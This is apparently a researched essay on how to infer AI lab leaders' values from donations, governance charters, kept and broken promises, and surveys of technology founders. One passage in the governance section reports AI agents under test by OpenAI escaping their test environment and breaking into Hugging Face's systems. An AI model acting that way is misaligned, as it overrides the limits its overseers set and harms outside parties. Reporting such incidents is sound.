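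Anthropic made its two gifts in February and July 2026. When it announced the second, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither could pay for efforts to influence elections at any level of government. The restriction on the first gift became public only in April. Until then the press had described that gift as election money, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the company disclosed the restriction after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The restriction is weak evidence that Anthropic objects to company money in elections, since the law may have left the company little choice.

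The restriction also matters less than it seems. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, such a nonprofit must spend less than half its money on politics, so for every dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on education, it can spend almost one more dollar from other donors on elections.

Brockman was also slow to correct the record. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he told OpenAI staff in June that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" but never announced it publicly. The public learned of it from the New York Times at the end of September. For months, both networks appeared to have more money than they did.

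### Policy aims and business interests

Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*). That position serves its donors' financial interests. Brockman owns a large stake in OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it, and rules that slow the release of new models could reduce OpenAI's profits. A single national standard would also be cheaper to follow than fifty state ones. But the donors may also believe in the policy. Andreessen argued in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and someone who believed this would have a reason to fund the group even without a stake in any AI company.

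Anthropic's position serves its business too. It asks for testing, public reporting and independent evaluation, much of which it already does, so new rules might burden its rivals more. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports and on copying American models, which would hurt its Chinese competitors. But it wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models, which could include its own, since they are among the most capable. A company that cared only about profit would be less likely to ask for that, though it might if it expected Congress to refuse.

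Brockman signed September's White House commitment for OpenAI while Leading the Future, a group he had funded, was working to elect opponents of AI restrictions. He has written that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation", and the group says it wants a strong national framework. A donor who wanted one national law and no state laws could consistently sign the commitment and fund the group. But his spending is better evidence than his statements of which rules he opposes, because almost everyone in the industry endorses some kind of regulation.

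Brockman's decision not to pay the second $25 million is harder to interpret. OpenAI employees had criticised the first gift, and some had pooled more than $200,000 for a rival group. Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about the distraction. He may have changed his mind about the policy, or he may have decided that it wasn't worth a quarrel with people he needed.

### How much the gifts cost

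The useful measure of a gift's cost is its share of the donor's wealth. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion at the time of the trial:

$25 million / $30 billion ≈ 0.08%

For a household with $200,000, the same share would be about $170. Adding the gift to MAGA Inc. doubles Brockman's share to 0.17%. Forbes put Andreessen's fortune at roughly $2 billion in 2025, so his $25 million was over 1% of it, about fifteen times Brockman's share without the MAGA Inc. gift. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company, which Campaign Legal Center valued in September at close to $1 trillion. If Amodei holds an average co-founder's stake, worth about $14 billion, his $1 million was 0.007% of it.

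These proportions somewhat understate the sacrifice, since founders can't always sell their stock to raise cash. Even so, none of the AI gifts, except perhaps those from Andreessen and Horowitz, was costly enough to show much devotion to the cause. The gifts do show which policies the donors favour, because people rarely pay even small sums to promote laws they dislike.

### Pledges and payments to charity

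Charitable pledges by AI founders and investors involve far larger shares of their wealth. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of theirs, which would take about $11 billion from a fortune of $14 billion and leave nearly $3 billion. A founder could live just as comfortably on $3 billion, so the real sacrifice would be the influence that the other $11 billion could buy. As Amodei stated it in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the pledge has no deadline or specified causes.

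Promises to give away wealth often go unfulfilled. The Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates started in 2010, asks billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman have all signed it. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, counted 22 American signers who had died by 2025 and judged that only eight had kept the pledge. The sample is small, but it gives a starting estimate of a little over a third for the chance that a signer will keep this unenforceable pledge.

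Altman helped fund a study of basic income. He proposed it in a January 2016 blog post, predicting that some form of basic income would eventually become national policy as technology eliminated jobs. He reportedly put $14 million of his own money into the study, which cost about $60 million. From 2020 to 2023, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) reported that the first group worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 less a year, not counting the payments.

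Altman funded research that could have embarrassed him, and the researchers published results that opponents of basic income could quote. This is decent evidence that he took job losses seriously before he led an AI company full-time, and some evidence about his judgement. But a basic income gives people money without giving them any say over AI, so someone who meant to keep all the power could support it sincerely, or to keep everyone else content.

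Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic, has one of the longest records among investors of money actually paid. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which says it has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014. The causes include malaria, the treatment of farm animals such as chickens, and the risks of AI. The farm animal grants are evidence of the couple's values because few people who cared only about their reputation would spend so much on that cause.

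But charity can also buy influence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that the main benefit would come from the partnership rather than the money. The stated purpose was to make AI development safer, and a board seat was a sensible way to pursue it, but a donor who simply wanted a say in a leading lab would have made the same deal.

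Other founders have kept control of wealth they pledged or gave away. In December 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged 99% of their Facebook shares to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a company they control that may also invest for profit and lobby. Facebook told its shareholders the same day that Zuckerberg intended to keep his majority of the votes for the foreseeable future. Musk has given billions of dollars' worth of Tesla stock to his own foundation, which must generally pay out about 5% of its assets each year. According to its 2023 tax return, it was $421 million behind on those payouts. Gifts like these can reduce a founder's fortune by billions of dollars while barely reducing their power.

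Andreessen and Horowitz promised in 2012, along with their firm's other partners, to give at least half of their lifetime venture capital income to charity, but they publish no running total that would let outsiders check their progress.

Anonymous gifts would be the best evidence, since they earn the donor no praise. In 2022 someone at High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that later created DeepSeek, gave 138 million yuan (about $20 million) to charity under the name "Ordinary Little Pig". Chinese media believe the donor was the founder, Liang Wenfeng, but outsiders can't be sure. If it was him, the gift is better evidence of his generosity than a public pledge of the same size would be.

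### Policy aims and final goals

Suppose 10% of rich AI investors who want to block state AI laws would give $25 million to a group like Leading the Future, and 1% of other rich AI investors would do so for access or to please their friends. The gift then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the estimated probability that the donor wants to block those laws from 50% to 91%.

The same gift is nearly useless for predicting whether the donor would share control of a superhuman AI once no rivals were left. Some people who oppose state laws expect fast progress to benefit everyone, and others want fewer limits on themselves. If the gift would be made by 6% of people who would share control and 7% of people who wouldn't, the likelihood ratio is about 0.86, which lowers a 50% estimate that the donor would share control only to 46%. Gifts to Public First are no more informative, because a leader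 can want rules for the whole industry and still hope to win.

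## Governance documents and the record of keeping them

An observer can learn which limits leaders accept for themselves by reading their *governance documents* (the charters, bylaws, trust deeds, safety policies and directives that set who may decide what) and checking whether the leaders followed them. Donations instead show which laws a leader wants for everyone.

To judge a governance document, a reader needs to know who can remove the leader, who can amend the text, what event triggers an obligation, who checks whether it has happened, and what the penalty is for a breach. A limit that a leader wrote and can repeal alone is very weak evidence of the leader's values, because someone who means to ignore it loses almost nothing by adopting it.

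Accepting a limit that others can enforce is some evidence of a leader's values, because the leader has to give something up. Keeping it later shows little, since the leader has no choice. Adopting a repealable limit also shows little at first, but if keeping it later requires a large sacrifice and the leader still does so, that is much better evidence, because the leader could easily have repealed it. Anthropic's two restrictions on military use were limits of this kind.

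### OpenAI's Charter and its new structure

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

Few promises would require a lab to give up more than the pledge in OpenAI's Charter, but OpenAI alone decides whether the conditions hold. If it judges that a rival isn't value-aligned, or that OpenAI itself is ahead, the pledge doesn't apply. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the pledge, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, though the Charter is still on OpenAI's website.

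OpenAI accepted firmer limits in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out:

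- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' money.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own rights.

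OpenAI can't end this agreement without the state's written consent, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's weakens these powers. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of OpenAI, so the decision to overrule the company would fall mostly to people who also govern it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the directors largely defer to Altman. The second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline for filling that seat.

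Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. It adds that the pledge to stop competing isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the result as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence of what Altman and his colleagues value, because officials demanded most of the limits. Delaware's attorney general called the talks "a long and intensive negotiation" (Delaware News, 2025). In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed that the nonprofit run charitable projects and have no control over the company. That proposal is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders would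 have chosen without pressure from officials, although it may partly have been an opening bid.

The safety committee has used its power at least twice. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested two release delays and met no resistance. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee did about the company's most serious known safety failure. In summer 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required".

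OpenAI also chose weaker wording when a breach could cost it money. The California law SB 53 allows penalties against a lab that breaks its own published safety framework. To comply, OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026, alongside its older, stricter one. OpenAI committed in the older framework to work with outside evaluators, but in the new one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". Any company's lawyers would probably draft an enforceable text cautiously, so this is weak evidence of bad faith, but it does suggest that readers should rely on the enforceable version.

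### Anthropic's trust

No regulator required Anthropic to create the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the main limit on its leaders' power. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports that the trust could at first elect one of five directors and was due to elect three later. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it now chooses four of seven. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Since a board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, directors whom the founders didn't choose could in principle remove Dario Amodei.

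For part of 2026, the trust's appointees didn't have a majority on Anthropic's board. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, the chief executive broke ties. Anthropic planned to amend the certificate for its IPO, so the tie rule may have changed, but the trust will still lose its majority whenever it leaves a seat empty.

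It is harder to establish who can change the trust itself, because Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement. Before the flotation, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, according to statements collected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a new class of employee shares that vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust can stop the founders from doing something their staff oppose, but not something both groups want, and employees who own stock may well want what raises its price.

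The trust's influence over the board also made Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance profit against the public good. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that duty. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway in deciding what benefits society.

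Founders who wanted permanent personal control would have been less likely to create such a trust, so it is moderately good evidence that Anthropic's founders were willing to share power. But they created it in 2023, when the company was far smaller. Later, when far more was at stake, they moved toward keeping control by giving themselves 50.1% of the general votes. That decision fits either a wish to protect the company's mission from impatient investors or a wish to protect their own power from everyone else. It also seems to have cost them little. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, so buyers paid about $93.5 billion for stock that could not outvote the founders while their special share lasted.

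### Labs with a controlling owner

At Meta, Zuckerberg's founder shares carry ten votes each. They gave him about 61% of the votes in 2025, although he owned about 13% of the company. In 2016 the board approved a new class of non-voting shares that would have let him give away most of his stock without losing control. He said he wanted to fund his philanthropy sooner. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial. The plan suggests he was more willing to give up the money than the votes.

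Hassabis has much less formal power over his lab, because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind outright. The lab's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. The founders may have wanted to protect the technology from commercial pressure, or to control it themselves.

In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, but it removed both exclusions in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. He may have come to believe this, but Google had kept the exclusions mostly while it gave up little by doing so.

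Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. CNBC later reported that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024. That same year, Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its public purpose. The benefit corporation status had imposed few duties on xAI, so it would have been easy to keep. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with extra votes.

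| Lab | Who can dismiss its head | Who outside management can enforce its limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | Two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The board, most of whose seats the trust fills | The trust, and shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board and controlling founders |
| Meta | Nobody without Zuckerberg's votes | Courts, if shareholders sue |
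| xAI | Nobody without Musk's votes | Courts, if shareholders sue |

These arrangements are very useful for predicting what will happen if a leader behaves badly. They are weaker evidence of the leader's values, because founders of technology companies commonly keep extra votes, and Zuckerberg arranged his long before Meta was a serious AI lab. Giving up control is less common, so it reveals more about a founder's values than keeping it does.

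### Terms attached to the money

Investors can change a lab's structure. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could reportedly demand their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank reserved the right to cut a planned $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. The restructuring therefore reflects investors' wishes as well as Altman's, though he chose to take money on those terms.

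It also removed the cap on investors' returns. Under the old rules, profits above 100 times the original investment would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer. In exchange, the Foundation received about a quarter of the company's equity and a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this bonus gives the Foundation, the safety committee's parent body, a reason to prefer speed.

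The voteless stock that Anthropic's business partners own generally gains votes when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic.

### Rules that officials write for themselves

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09, reissued in January 2023) requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though people often think it does. Senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

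The department wrote this limit and can rewrite it, so only a law passed by Congress would constrain a defence secretary who wanted a different rule. The officials who check compliance also work for the person who would want the weapon. Hegseth inherited the text, so it is weak evidence of his values. His AI strategy of January 2026 is better evidence. It ordered the "any lawful use" terms, called for new commercial models to reach the department within 30 days of release, and created a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. The weapons directive is one such requirement. It is unclear whether the board could waive it, but a leader who highly valued such internal limits would be less likely to create a board to waive them.

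### Scoring companies on their promises

Several groups have tried to measure whether companies keep their promises. A 2025 study of the White House commitments, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, from theft. The average score there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

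The study gave credit only for what companies had disclosed. A company that guarded its weights well but did not disclose how would also get zero, so the scores measure openness at least as much as honesty.

Promises with a deadline are easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 had published policies by March 2025. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft. It gave itself three months to produce a revised version, missed that deadline too, and published one in August.

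The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, asks outside experts to grade companies on a wider set of questions. In its December 2025 index, they used 35 indicators in six areas, with grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points:

| Company | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
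| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

The top three scored far above the rest, but small differences within each group probably mean little. The index also combines whether companies kept their promises with how much they disclosed and what the graders think a safe company would do, so a low grade doesn't show that a company broke a promise.

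In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments from OpenAI's restructuring. It judged OpenAI compliant with five, partly compliant with one and possibly in breach of three. It couldn't yet judge another three, one of which Christiano's appointment has since settled. It presumed compliance with the remaining eight because nothing public suggested otherwise. Even determined critics with a list of specific promises could confirm compliance with only a quarter of them.

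Counting broken promises also favors labs that promise nothing, because they have no promises to break. Meta, for example, never promised a share of its computing power to alignment research, so it could not be counted as breaking such a promise.

### Three promises that changed

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligent AI, and said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort over four years. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", and people familiar with its work told reporters that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI replied that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company.

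That reading is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which introduced the team and the computing power together. But the pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its initial computing power is only 2.5% of what it has three years later. OpenAI published no figures that would let outsiders check either version.

OpenAI's exit agreements became public the same month. Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, that he was embarrassed, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI such powers and carried his signature. Executives sign many things they haven't read, so the signature doesn't prove that he knew.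 OpenAI removed the terms and released former employees from them, but only after the press exposed them, when keeping them would have hurt the company.

Anthropic changed its policy more openly. In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker policy under which it would no longer pause alone in most circumstances. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also added regular public risk reports and some outside review.

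Kaplan's argument may be correct, but competitors were an obvious possibility in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when others don't pause. The revision came the same week Amodei refused Hegseth's demand. Anthropic could have repealed either limit alone. It kept the one that put revenue at risk and dropped the one that could have made it fall behind competitors, which suggests its leaders may be more willing to give up money than their competitive position. The six-week training delay in November is some evidence against that, though the sacrifice was small.

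### How much one act predicts

A single act, such as a broken promise, is a poor predictor of how someone will behave in other situations. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to lie, cheat and steal. A child who cheated on one test was only slightly more likely to be dishonest on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued from this and similar research that the correlation between behaviour in one situation and another rarely exceeds about 0.3, and that broad traits such as honesty therefore explain much less than people suppose.

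Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that Mischel was judging traits by single acts, which are heavily influenced by chance. He had people record their feelings and behaviour daily for several weeks. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over many days were often very stable. The formula for combining raters, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), also gives the reliability of a record of k acts, where r is now the average correlation between single acts.

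With r = 0.2, the reliability is 0.2 for one act, 0.5 for an average of four, and 2 / 2.8 ≈ 0.71 for an average of ten. So we should expect people's averages over ten acts to correlate at about 0.71 with their averages over another ten.

The decision that observers of AI leaders fear most may come only once, and an average can't remove the chance in a single future act. The expected correlation between a record and one new act is

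√(r × reliability) = √(0.2 × 0.71) ≈ 0.38

That is nearly twice as good as predicting from one act, but far from certainty.

In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake reported a study of students' conscientiousness in many settings. Averaging repeated observations made behaviour in the same setting much more predictable, but hardly improved predictions from one setting to another. A leader's conduct in ten launches under competitive pressure may therefore be a good guide to the eleventh, but a poor one to what the same leader would do without competitors. A varied record, covering dealings with regulators, staff, partners and rivals, is more useful than a long record of one kind of dealing.

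A company's acts also only partly reflect its leader's decisions. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives who moved between large American companies and found in 2003 that individual managers affected investment, debt and acquisitions, but differences between the companies explained far more. Founders with voting control probably matter more than hired managers do. Still, Altman answered to investors with deadlines, and Hassabis answers to Alphabet. An observer should give most weight to acts that the leader personally decided, such as Amodei's refusal or Hegseth's strategy. If the leader decided only three of a company's ten recorded acts, the record's reliability as evidence about that person falls from 0.71 to 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43.

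## Surveys and war games

The records of individual leaders are too uneven to compare easily, whereas a survey can put the same questions to hundreds of people in the same week. Anonymous respondents also have little reason to manage their image, because nobody will praise or blame them for their answers. But anonymity also keeps outsiders from looking up what Altman or Hegseth said, and there are too few likely controllers to survey as a group. At best, surveys give base rates for larger groups that resemble the likely controllers in some way, such as technology founders, rich people, AI researchers and military officers.

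### What technology founders wanted in 2017

The most detailed evidence on founders, now almost ten years old, comes from *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, by Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra. In February 2017 they emailed 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies (16%) and analysed the 603 from US citizens and residents. In the same week they put the same questions to 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

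Most of the founders were Democrats, and on many issues they were well to the left of the public. 83% backed higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, 76% backed them on incomes above $250,000, and 82% supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But 82% also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

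Most of the founders were not libertarians in the usual sense. Only 23.5% said they wanted a government limited to defence and policing, with everyone free to earn as much as they could, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors.

The researchers also asked everyone to choose between four combinations of policies:

| Preferred policy | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
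|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy for social programmes, but don't regulate business tightly | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Tax the wealthy and regulate tightly | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |
| Regulate tightly, but don't tax | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |

The last column represents only about 70 self-described millionaires from an online survey. Even so, no other group of adults in the study favored the first option nearly as much as the founders did. Malhotra (2023) calls this combination of views "liberal-tarianism" in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*.

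Supporting a tax in an anonymous survey doesn't commit anyone to paying it, so the researchers compared the answers with donation records. People who work in technology, including those among the 400 richest Americans, had long given more to Democrats than to Republicans. These records make it unlikely that the founders were misreporting their party, but a gift to a candidate doesn't show whether the donor wants to pay more tax. Founders also hold much of their wealth in shares, which a higher income tax wouldn't affect until they sold.

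In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein reported that 80% of the founders would put economic growth ahead of policies that increased equality but slowed growth. He concluded that they care more about raising everyone's living standards than about parity between groups, including concerns about concentrated power. A leader with these views who controlled advanced AI could sincerely want to make everyone richer without wanting to share control.

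In a pilot survey with only 53 founders, 21% of them chose the gap between rich and poor as an important issue, against 19% of Democrats. Ferenstein also concluded from this that founders were unusually concerned about the gap, but with so few founders, a two-point difference means nothing.

### Principle or self-interest

Founders who oppose regulation may simply be protecting their companies. To test this, Broockman and colleagues asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' practice was fair, although few founders are likely to have had a financial stake in floristry. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists' practice was unfair.

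In a second experiment, the researchers replaced "business" with "the technology industry" in the statement "Government regulation of business does more harm than good". This raised agreement by 0.28 points on a four-point scale among founders, 0.19 among Democrats in the public and 0.46 among Democratic donors. The founders therefore didn't favour their own industry more than other people did. They were also almost as keen to weaken unions of government employees (72%) as unions in private companies (76%), though only private-sector unions could organise the founders' own staff.

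These results suggest that many founders dislike regulation on principle. But they don't rule out broader self-interest, since anyone who runs a business gains if people generally accept that owners may set prices and dismiss staff as they like. Broockman himself told Gelfand (*The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, 2020) that he was sure self-interest explained at least some of the founders' views.

In 2018 the researchers surveyed students at Stanford, the university that produces the most founders, to see whether people hold these views before they start a business career. Among computer science students, 57% chose taxing the wealthy without tight regulation, nearly the same share as among founders. Only 39% of biology students did.

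On unions, however, the computer science students looked like ordinary Democrats. Only about a quarter wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, compared with three-quarters of founders. The founders may have acquired that view by employing people. A later study by Malhotra and others supports this explanation, finding that running a small business leads people to adopt conservative views on regulation. Personality didn't explain why owners lean right, though Malhotra had expected it to, according to Stanford GSB's *A Closer Look at Small Business Owners Reveals Their Political Preferences*. If running a small firm can change someone's politics, a lab head's views from before founding the lab may be a poor guide to their views now.

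### The founders who didn't answer

Five out of six founders ignored the 2017 survey, and nobody knows what they thought. The economist Charles Manski developed a way of calculating how much this matters without assuming anything about the people who are missing. If every founder who didn't reply opposed higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, support in the whole group would be

0.16 × 76% ≈ 12%

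and if all of them supported higher taxes, it would be

0.16 × 76% + 0.84 × 100% ≈ 96%

Strictly speaking, the survey shows only that between 12% and 96% of the founders on the list supported the tax. The width of that range is the share who didn't answer, so emailing ten times as many people wouldn't narrow it if only 16% of them replied.

A narrower range requires an assumption about how much respondents differ from those who didn't reply. The researchers compared respondents with the full list on facts they could look up. Men made up 87% of respondents and 89% of the list, while 32% of respondents and 31% of the list lived in California. But founders whose companies had been bought or gone public made up 16% of the list and only 5% of respondents. Some of those missing founders were probably among the richest and most powerful. Weighting the answers to correct for such differences barely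 changed the results, but it can't correct for differences in opinion between founders who match on the facts the researchers checked.

Other surveys of political elites give some idea of how large that difference could be. *Mass versus Donor Attitudes on the Importance of Supreme Court Nominations*, by Canes-Wrone, Kastellec and Student, describes a survey sent to 69,062 donors in 2019. Registered Democrats made up 28.8% of the donors contacted but 36.8% of those who replied, while registered Republicans made up 18.8% of those contacted but 12.4% of those who replied. Democrats were therefore almost twice as likely as Republicans to reply. In the 2017 survey of donors, they were more than three times as likely.

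If supporters of the tax were k times as likely to reply as opponents, then

true odds of support = observed odds / k

The observed odds of support are 76/24, or about 3.2. If supporters were twice as likely as others to reply (k = 2), true support is about 61%. If they were 3.4 times as likely, the ratio in the 2017 donor survey, it is about 48%. For true support to be as low as 12%, they would have to be about 23 times as likely to reply, and nothing in these surveys suggests a gap close to that large. True support between about half and a little over three-quarters therefore seems reasonable, though this range would be wrong if founders differ from donors in who answers surveys.

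The same reasoning makes the founders' dislike of regulation more credible, because if Democrats were more willing to reply, the survey probably understated how many founders wanted to make firing easier. The most surprising finding, that people who dislike regulation also support high taxes, depends more on who answered.

Even with a perfect response rate, these founders wouldn't have been a good sample of the people likely to control advanced AI. The typical respondent was a millionaire running a company with about 100 employees. The researchers also didn't ask whether anyone should be able to overrule a founder, or how to govern a technology more powerful than any state. Their questions about regulation covered subjects like taxis, drones and self-driving cars, and someone who wants few rules for taxis might want strict ones for superintelligence.

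### Rich people in general

Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area in 2011 and published the results in 2013. Half of them had at least $7.5 million. They were much more conservative on economic policy than the public. Only 17% thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the public, and about a third supported tax-funded national health insurance.

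The contrast with the technology founders is partly due to wording, since "heavy taxes" sounds worse than higher ones. But the gap on health care is probably too wide for wording alone to explain. Using the Chicago results as a base rate for a technology founder in 2017 would probably have led to a badly wrong estimate of the founder's views on taxes. The founders' survey might be similarly misleading about investors who made their money in finance. Neither survey is much help in estimating the values of people with tens of billions of dollars, who are too rare to appear in either sample.

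### How technology leaders have moved since 2024

The founders' survey is also out of date. By 2023, Malhotra suspected that technology elites had moved right on issues such as free speech and Covid restrictions, but he said he had no survey evidence. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group of founders the 2017 questions since. Donations are the best substitute, but they are harder to interpret.

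FlowingData's *Political contributions from billionaires* (2025) reports on a Washington Post analysis of political giving by the 100 richest Americans, who include many technology founders. The analysis found that many of the technology billionaires supported Republicans in 2024. But about 80% of donations from the wider communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in that election cycle, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025).

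Both can be true because the second figure includes employees. Fortune (2025) described a similar gap between leaders who had moved right and a local workforce that mostly had not. In July 2024, MacLellan (2024) judged reports of Silicon Valley becoming a Republican stronghold to be exaggerated. An essay in The New York Review of Books that year called support for Trump a minority tendency even among the technology elite.

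Polls from the campaign can't show how large that minority was. A group of investors who had signed a pledge called "VCs for Kamala" surveyed its members in 2024. Quartz reported that 96% of them felt aligned with Kamala Harris's views on social and economic issues, and that 98% agreed that a "handful of billionaires" couldn't accurately represent the industry's views. The first figure is close to meaningless because the members had joined by endorsing Harris. The second is hardly better, because they had organised partly in response to the billionaires who backed Trump.

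Dollar totals can also exaggerate how much founders agree. In 2016, Silicon Valley gave Hillary Clinton 60 times as much as it gave Trump, according to UnHerd, but in the founders' survey her supporters outnumbered his by less than nine to one. A few very large gifts to Trump could likewise have exaggerated the swing in 2024.

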